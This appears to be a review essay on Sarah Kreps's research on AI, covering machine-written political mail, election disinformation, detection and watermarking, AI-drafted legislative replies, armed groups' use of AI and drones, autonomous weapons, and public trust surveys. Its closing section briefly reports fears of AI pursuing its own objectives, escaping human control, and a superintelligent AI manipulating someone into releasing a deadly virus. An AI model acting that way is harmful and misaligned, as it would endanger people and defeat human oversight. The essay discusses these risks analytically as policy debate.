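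The 2024 elections gave the inference little support. Jackson and Harper (2025), in *Promise and Peril*, list a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice that told people not to vote in a primary, and Russian interference that used generative AI, but many of the predicted threats did not appear. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on results. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, is more worried and cites a fabricated recording of a Slovak candidate that spread days before the close 2023 election. Altman says only that the recording "potentially" swayed the vote.

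Campaigns now use AI more than they did in 2024. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (Javaid, 2026) reports that some campaigns had bots text voters in a candidate's style before the 2026 midterms. The experiments with voters showed that models can be persuasive in conversation, so a quiet 2024 is a poor guide to later elections.

Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, argued that attention should move from election-day disasters to slower damage. They fear that AI will replace political communication between citizens and representatives. This is close to what Kreps and Kriner wrote about representation and to what happened in California. They also expect AI to concentrate wealth and power and to further weaken reliable news organizations. The 2023 essay concentrates on what malicious users might do and barely discusses ownership or money.

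### Doubt about everything

The essay argues that fake content does harm even when nobody believes it. People who know that any text or picture may be fake stop believing even the true ones and rely on their party to tell them what is true. Distrust of the media then spreads to government. In *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (Kreps 2023), her slides for a White House advisory council, Kreps warned that people might believe everything, "or worse, nothing at all". None of the experiments had tested this chain of effects.

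One example of the argument's first link came in August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at a rally. *Apocalypse later* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) points out that the crowd was real. The episode shows a politician exploiting doubt about genuine evidence, but it doesn't show how many people came to share that doubt.

Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked. They judged that 46 had substantive potential for harm and 66 had little or none, 24 of them because too few people believed the claim. Fact-checkers had chosen the items, so the proportions may not hold for AI content in general. The paper also cites research linking the belief that disinformation is widespread to lower satisfaction with democracy. If that belief causes the dissatisfaction,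 alarming essays about AI could add to it.

Citizens' trust also matters, since they may stop writing if they expect officials to mistake their letters for machine output. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) planned a survey experiment on that question to extend Kreps and Kriner's work.

### Detectors, watermarks and careful readers

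Kreps and Kriner hoped that software could recognize machine-written text, and put the accuracy of such tools at close to 90%. But a tool that accurate could still wrongly flag many letters from people. If 100 of every 1,000 letters come from a model and the detector is right about 90% of both kinds, it will flag 90 of the model's letters and 90 of the 900 that people wrote, so half of the flagged letters will be from people. Professionals still find detection difficult, too. Full Fact was unequivocal about the use of AI in only 33 of the 112 British cases, many of which were videos or images.

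A machine-written letter may also be genuine. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over refused environmental records, stopped accepting them by email in 2026 after receiving long, error-filled submissions written by AI. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) notes that each appeal costs €50 and that the office had no evidence of automated appeals. The senders were probably real people who had used a chatbot. California legislators face the same difficulty with SB 1159, a bill on AI and public participation that passed the state Senate 38–0. A filter that blocked AI text would also block individuals who had used AI to help draft their comments, a use that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) acknowledges.

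The essay also argued that AI companies should take responsibility for what their models produce. A company can train a model to refuse questions about attacking nuclear command systems. But a request for help writing to a regulator is legitimate, and a model cannot easily verify whether the person whose name is on the letter has agreed to send it.

Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI output, have advanced more for pictures than for letters. Google's SynthID can help experts identify fake video, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that Google has agreed with Nvidia and OpenAI to extend watermarking to more products. California began enforcing transparency rules for AI content in August 2026. Local News Matters' *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* describes tools that look for an embedded record of a file's origin instead of guessing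 from its content. But Altman warns that newer models can already erase or alter such marks, and an embedded record is lost when someone pastes a letter into an email as plain text.

Some of Kreps and Kriner's advice on digital literacy is now less useful. They told readers to learn to recognize ChatGPT's bland, formulaic style, but models have improved and users can ask for a different style. Their other suggestion, to check doubtful claims against independent sources, still works. The Idaho lawmakers and the Southern California agency both found evidence of fakes by asking the supposed senders. This takes time, and in California most of the people contacted never replied.

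Officials can also rely less on mail and more on polls and town meetings, as Kreps and Kriner recommended. It is harder to fake a crowd in person, but the people who attend may not represent the district. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites a study of 115 California cities in which people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than their neighbors.

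### Letting AI answer the mail

Kreps also thought language models could be useful in the legislative offices that receive this mail. With Maurice Jakesch, she tested how people react to AI-assisted replies from a legislator. According to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), participants saw replies that a person had written with AI support, that AI had written under human oversight, or that AI had written alone, along with either an ordinary human reply or generic boilerplate. They rated whether the legislator could be trusted. Boilerplate received low ratings, and the AI-assisted replies received much higher ones, especially when a human was involved. A second experiment compared relevant AI replies with irrelevant ones, because a poor reply might reduce trust in a legislator.

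In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), Fu, Newman and colleagues, including Kreps, studied how people write such replies. They had 120 people play legislative staffers and answer three emails each. A third had no help, a third could ask GPT-3 for single sentences, and a third could ask it for a whole draft.

Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1:

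| Type of reply | Mean time for three replies | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human, no AI | 16.4 minutes | 0.57 |
| Human with suggested sentences | 15.8 minutes | 0.60 |
| Human with a suggested draft | 8.5 minutes | 0.69 |
| GPT-3 alone | – | 0.62 |
| Generic automatic reply | – | 0.24 |

Whole drafts halved the time participants took to reply, but participants edited them little. About three-quarters of the text in their replies came from GPT-3, and in 26% of cases they sent the draft unchanged. The participants were online workers with an interest in politics, and they had no employer who could be embarrassed by their replies. A real staffer would have to check that a draft did not commit the legislator to the wrong position, which would use up some of the time saved. The raters could not judge whether replies stated a legislator's position accurately.

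Half of the raters saw a notice when AI had contributed to a reply. With the notice, the rating fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for edited drafts and from 0.62 to 0.56 for replies by GPT-3 alone. Fu and colleagues treated both drops as uncertain, giving p-values of 0.08 and 0.07. The second p-value does not match its test statistic of 2.67, which would normally mean a p-value below 0.01, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. Even with the notice, both kinds of reply scored far above the automatic reply.

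Participants who had used whole drafts were keen to use the system for their own email but less comfortable with their legislators using it to answer them. Kreps and Kriner's reasoning about letters suggests why. A legislator can take a letter as evidence of a constituent's attention because it took effort to write, and a constituent can take a reply the same way. If both sides hand the writing to a model, they lose that evidence.

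Slow replies may not be the main problem. In testimony to a House committee, Neblo (2025) agreed that newsletters and automated responses leave constituents dissatisfied, but attributed this more to mismatched ideas about representation than to a lack of staff. The GovLab asked whether legislators who can answer faster will pay more attention to what people write. The two Cornell studies measured how constituents judge a reply, but did not test whether anyone in the office had read and understood the letter.

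## Armed groups, military AI and policy advice since 2021

*Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021), a Brookings Institution report on nonstate actors (people and groups not tied to a government), examined three uses of AI, including machine-written text. Kreps was mainly concerned with terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers. She argued that AI would reach them far more easily than nuclear weapons had, and that bans would do little to stop this.

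Building a nuclear weapon takes a lot of money, scarce materials and scientific expertise, and the states that have all of these want to keep the weapons from others. Kreps thought AI was different because some of the code was open to anyone, costs were falling fast, and most development was civilian. Self-driving vehicles alone had attracted about $7.7 billion in investment, while the American defense sector expected to spend $4 billion on AI research and development in 2020. Governments can hardly restrict a technology that companies and universities are developing for ordinary customers.

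Her argument fits the use of AI better than its development. Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a later Brookings collection by American and Chinese scholars, that most of the top models come from companies in the United States and China, which also have the most powerful computing clusters. But anyone can use such a model for a few hundred dollars. The companies that run these models can restrict what the models will do for customers, a form of control that Kreps did not discuss in 2021. This control doesn't extend to openly released models, because developers cannot take them back.

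### Drones, hacking and false news

Kreps had the most evidence on drones. She cited an open-source study that counted 440 attacks by nonstate actors using armed drones, 99% of them between August 2016 and March 2020. All but seven took place in the Middle East and North Africa. In Mosul, the Islamic State group flew about 300 drone missions in one month, about a third of them armed strikes. Its small quadcopters cost about $650 each. Kreps compared this with $22,000 for an American armed drone, which is too low for a Predator or Reaper, since those cost millions.

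The count shows that armed groups quickly adopt cheap consumer technology. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people still chose the targets. Kreps expected armed groups to acquire drones that could find targets on their own or coordinate in swarms. Chan still says only that AI may make it possible for such groups to use autonomous drones, and gives no example of an attack.

Kreps's main example of a cyberattack was the 2021 extortion of Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the American East Coast. She did not say that the hackers had used AI. She predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper, better targeted and more convincing, and that attackers would stay ahead of defenders who also used it.

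The low price of today's models supports her prediction about cost. Chan warns that hundreds or thousands of AI agents could work in parallel to find and exploit weaknesses, and that an attack on a large bank or utility might destabilize a country's financial or energy system. This scenario is hypothetical, and neither Chan nor Kreps shows that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Kreps worried about disinformation on battlefields as well as in elections. An armed group might forge a commander's message to confuse troops or turn the public against a war. Terrorist groups in India had already used fake videos and photographs to incite violence. As with drones, this showed that such groups had a motive to use AI, but not how much AI would help them.

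Kreps left out biological weapons, which Chan considers a particularly serious danger because AI could give nonexperts knowledge that once took years of training. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, argued that an AI design tool is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily, so governments can reduce the risk without restricting AI itself.

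### The case against bans

Kreps thought a general ban on AI was unworkable because too many people already used it in voice assistants and writing tools. Bans on "unacceptable" uses seemed too vague to her. A treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack, would be more specific. Twenty-eight governments had proposed one by 2021, but the United States and Russia were blocking any binding agreement at the United Nations.

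She compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma. All countries might be better off without such weapons, but each has a reason to build them in case the others do. Even if governments reached an agreement, terrorists would ignore it.

Kreps preferred several smaller measures. Manufacturers could program drones not to enter certain places, such as military bases. Governments could pay for more technical research and training, which would help them build defenses and trace attacks. She pointed to a bill the Senate passed in 2021 that would authorize $190 billion to strengthen American technology. Democracies could also agree on norms for using AI, which might make it harder for armed groups to obtain the technology from states.

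That last proposal fits poorly with her argument about terrorists. If norms can limit exports to groups that never accepted them, a treaty could too. Her stronger objection to a treaty is that the main military powers won't sign it. Software limits also restrict only people who buy from a cooperating manufacturer and don't modify the software. The limits may still be worth having, because the Islamic State group relied on commercial drones and few would-be attackers are engineers.

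Chan proposed that the United States and China agree on common limits for their models, so that a malicious user refused by one country's systems could not turn to the other's. Chan also suggested that the two governments share information about attempted misuse and set up an emergency line. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, liked these ideas but doubted they would be enough while the two countries were preparing to use advanced technology against each other. He also thought AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, because computers lack the large, distinctive facilities that inspectors can look for.

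### Can a weapon judge proportionality?

The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Kreps doubted that anyone could program this rule, called proportionality, into a weapon. Engineers might train a drone to tell combatants from civilians, but even a drone that never confused the two would need to decide what to do when both were present.

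Her example was a person putting on a suicide vest as a young girl walks nearby. Programmers could program the drone to call off any strike when a child is within 25 meters. But the child might be carrying a weapon, or the bomber might be about to attack a school. The law sets no number of acceptable deaths, and nobody can list every circumstance in advance.

Machine learning resolves part of this objection, because a trained model can respond to situations that no programmer listed. But someone would still have to decide which strikes in the training data were proportionate, and experienced commanders may disagree. That disagreement would also make it hard to test whether the finished weapon complied with the law.

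Kreps nevertheless thought AI might reduce civilian deaths, because tired or emotional soldiers make mistakes that a machine might avoid. She cited the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, apparently by Israel, with a remotely operated machine gun. AI helped identify him and corrected for the delay in the connection. His wife, who was sitting next to him, survived. But a person fired the gun, so the case is evidence for AI that assists a human and only weak evidence about weapons that act alone.

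The norm Kreps recommended would leave the final decision to kill to a human. This is close in substance to the ban she opposed, because a weapon that needs a human decision to kill is not autonomous. Governments would find a norm easier to accept than a treaty, but also easier to abandon.

Either one would be hard to enforce. In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could operate under human control or attack on its own. United Nations investigators described it as a lethal autonomous weapon, but Kreps noted that their report left unclear whether it had fired in autonomous mode. Someone who later examined the drone might not be able to tell which mode it had used.

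### The "trust paradox" experiment

Kreps also studied which uses of AI the public would accept. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) reported two survey experiments on 1,008 Americans. In October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the company Lucid recruited them to match the US population by age, gender, race and location.

The first was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of the cases they describe to estimate the effect of each. The cases were self-driving cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. They also varied in how much control a human had, how accurate the system was and who regulated it, making 135 possible combinations. The authors wrote that each person saw four, but their 5,040 observations work out to five each. Respondents rated their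 support for each use of AI and their trust in it from 1 to 5.

Support exceeded trust for all five uses. The authors called this a trust paradox, meaning that people are willing to use AI they do not trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap ranged only from 0.045 for social media moderation to 0.059 for police surveillance. The average gap was about 0.2 points on the original five-point scale.

The published regression implies average ratings of about 3.5 for support and 3.3 for trust. Both are above the midpoint of 3, so on average people mildly trusted these uses of AI and supported them slightly more, which is hardly a paradox. A better test would count the people who supported a use they said they distrusted. The gap between support and trust was also about as large when a human had full control (0.052) as when the machine did (0.049), so it may reflect how people answer such questions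 more than anything about AI.

Respondents cared most about accuracy. A system that was right 99% of the time received about 0.4 points more support than one right 85% of the time. Full autonomy reduced support by about 0.13 points compared with full human control, and the choice of regulator made no clear difference. The authors wrote that people preferred shared control to full human control, but the difference was not significant in their regression.

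In the second experiment, some respondents read about AI in general and others about AI in drones, cars or social media moderation. The AI either assisted human judgment or replaced it. Support and trust were lowest for social media moderation without human judgment, both more than 18% below the general group. Respondents who read about this use were less likely to believe that the benefits outweighed the risks, that safeguards would improve, that AI was an efficient substitute for people, or that they would miss out by not using it.

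Those beliefs may help explain why people disliked automated moderation, if nothing else influenced both the beliefs and the ratings. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that, as the authors acknowledged. The beliefs also can't explain the paradox, because they accompanied both lower support and lower trust.

Respondents were more favorable to drones when AI replaced human judgment than when it assisted, even though full autonomy had reduced support in the first experiment. The authors suggested that some respondents may not have known that humans still authorize drone strikes. The study is therefore a poor guide to whether Americans would accept autonomous weapons.

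### The Tech Policy Institute and the White House

Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who co-wrote the study, is a senior fellow at Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, which Kreps has directed since 2022. The institute brings engineers and social scientists together to work on AI, cybersecurity, cryptocurrency, supercomputing and drones, according to Cornell Policy Review's *CPR Tech Magazine* (2025). In August 2024 it hosted a workshop on the future of drone warfare as part of a NATO-supported project, according to Cornell University's *BTPI leads NATO policy work on drone warfare* (2024).

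The institute also runs crisis simulations. In early 2026, Lushenko and another fellow helped guide one on national security threats for congressional staff from both parties, according to posts by the Cornell Tech Policy Institute (2026). Much of the institute's money comes from military sources, which is relevant to its advice on weapons. The US Department of Defense gave it $3 million in 2025, and the Royal Navy funded a workshop on Arctic security that November.

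Kreps presented her research on AI-written text to the president's science advisers on May 19, 2023. Her slides began with a political message that set starving homeless veterans against refugees, then quoted a 2019 Senate report warning that others would copy Russia's methods. She told the advisers that people could not distinguish human from AI-generated content "across all text types". This claim went further than her news experiments, which had measured whether people believed what they read, not whether they could tell if AI had written it.

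She recommended lessons for internet users based on how people respond to AI text. She also suggested using language models to filter out inauthentic messages and to connect legislators with constituents. But if people can't recognize machine-written letters, a legislator's staff couldn't check the filter's decisions by reading the mail.

In December 2025 Kreps discussed on WOSU, an Ohio public radio station, whether cuts to research funding could drive scientists out of the United States. The question is relevant to her 2021 advice, which relied on the country having more scientists and engineers. In 2026 she and Kriner published *Checking the Costs of War*, an edited book about what restrains presidents from using military force.

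In early 2026 the institute followed the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In 2021 Kreps had asked companies to build in limits that would hinder terrorists. The dispute raised the harder question of whether a company should be able to limit what its own government does.

### Existential risk

In their 2023 essay on democracy, Kreps and Kriner described existential risk from AI, the danger that it could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as neither imminent nor necessarily plausible. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, took the opposite view in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. He warned that AI with superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years and that nobody could guarantee control over it, according to the journal's *Will AI End Democracy?*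 (2023). Tom Davidson, another contributor, wrote about the danger of AI systems pursuing their own objectives.

They disagreed about how soon such systems might exist and whether people could control them. Bengio's view on timing now looks more accurate. Chan describes publicly available models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and program better than all but the best humans. These abilities make powerful AI seem closer, but they don't show whether people would lose control of it.

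More people in positions of power now take that possibility seriously. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*. Bengio also spoke there, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Altman's warning makes the danger harder to leave out of a discussion of AI policy, though it is not independent evidence of that danger.

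O'Hanlon mentions Bengio's fear that a superintelligent AI could manipulate someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. This overlaps with the risk Kreps studied in 2021, that malicious people might use AI, but she had not considered that an AI might itself use such people.

### The cycle in *Harnessing Disruption*

Kreps's latest book treats AI as one of a series of disruptive technologies. In *Harnessing Disruption*, from Oxford University Press, she describes a cycle of five stages: a technology emerges, people give early warnings, a crisis occurs, governments set an agenda, and institutions respond. She counts nuclear arms control as a successful response and social media as a case where the response came too late or failed. (Two booksellers, Massive Bookshop in the United States and Booktopia in Australia, give October 1, 2026, as its publication date.)

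For AI, the cycle implies that governments should work out which stage they are in and build institutions early enough to act before the damage becomes irreversible, rather than try to prevent all disruption. This means preparing rules while the evidence still consists mostly of warnings.

The stages may be easier to recognize afterwards than at the time. The flood of emails to Southern California's air-quality agency in 2025, for example, could be an early warning or the start of a crisis. Responses can also come before the warnings end. California was already enforcing transparency rules for AI content when Altman and Bengio addressed the Security Council.

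The nuclear example is less encouraging than it looks, for reasons Kreps gave in 2021. Nuclear weapons were expensive, and the few states that could make them wanted to stop others from getting them. Social media is more like AI in that private companies developed it for the public and it spread worldwide before anyone understood its effects. If Bengio is right, governments also cannot safely wait to learn from a crisis, as they usually do in Kreps's cycle. They would have to agree on rules at the warning stage, when people still disagree about whether the danger is real.
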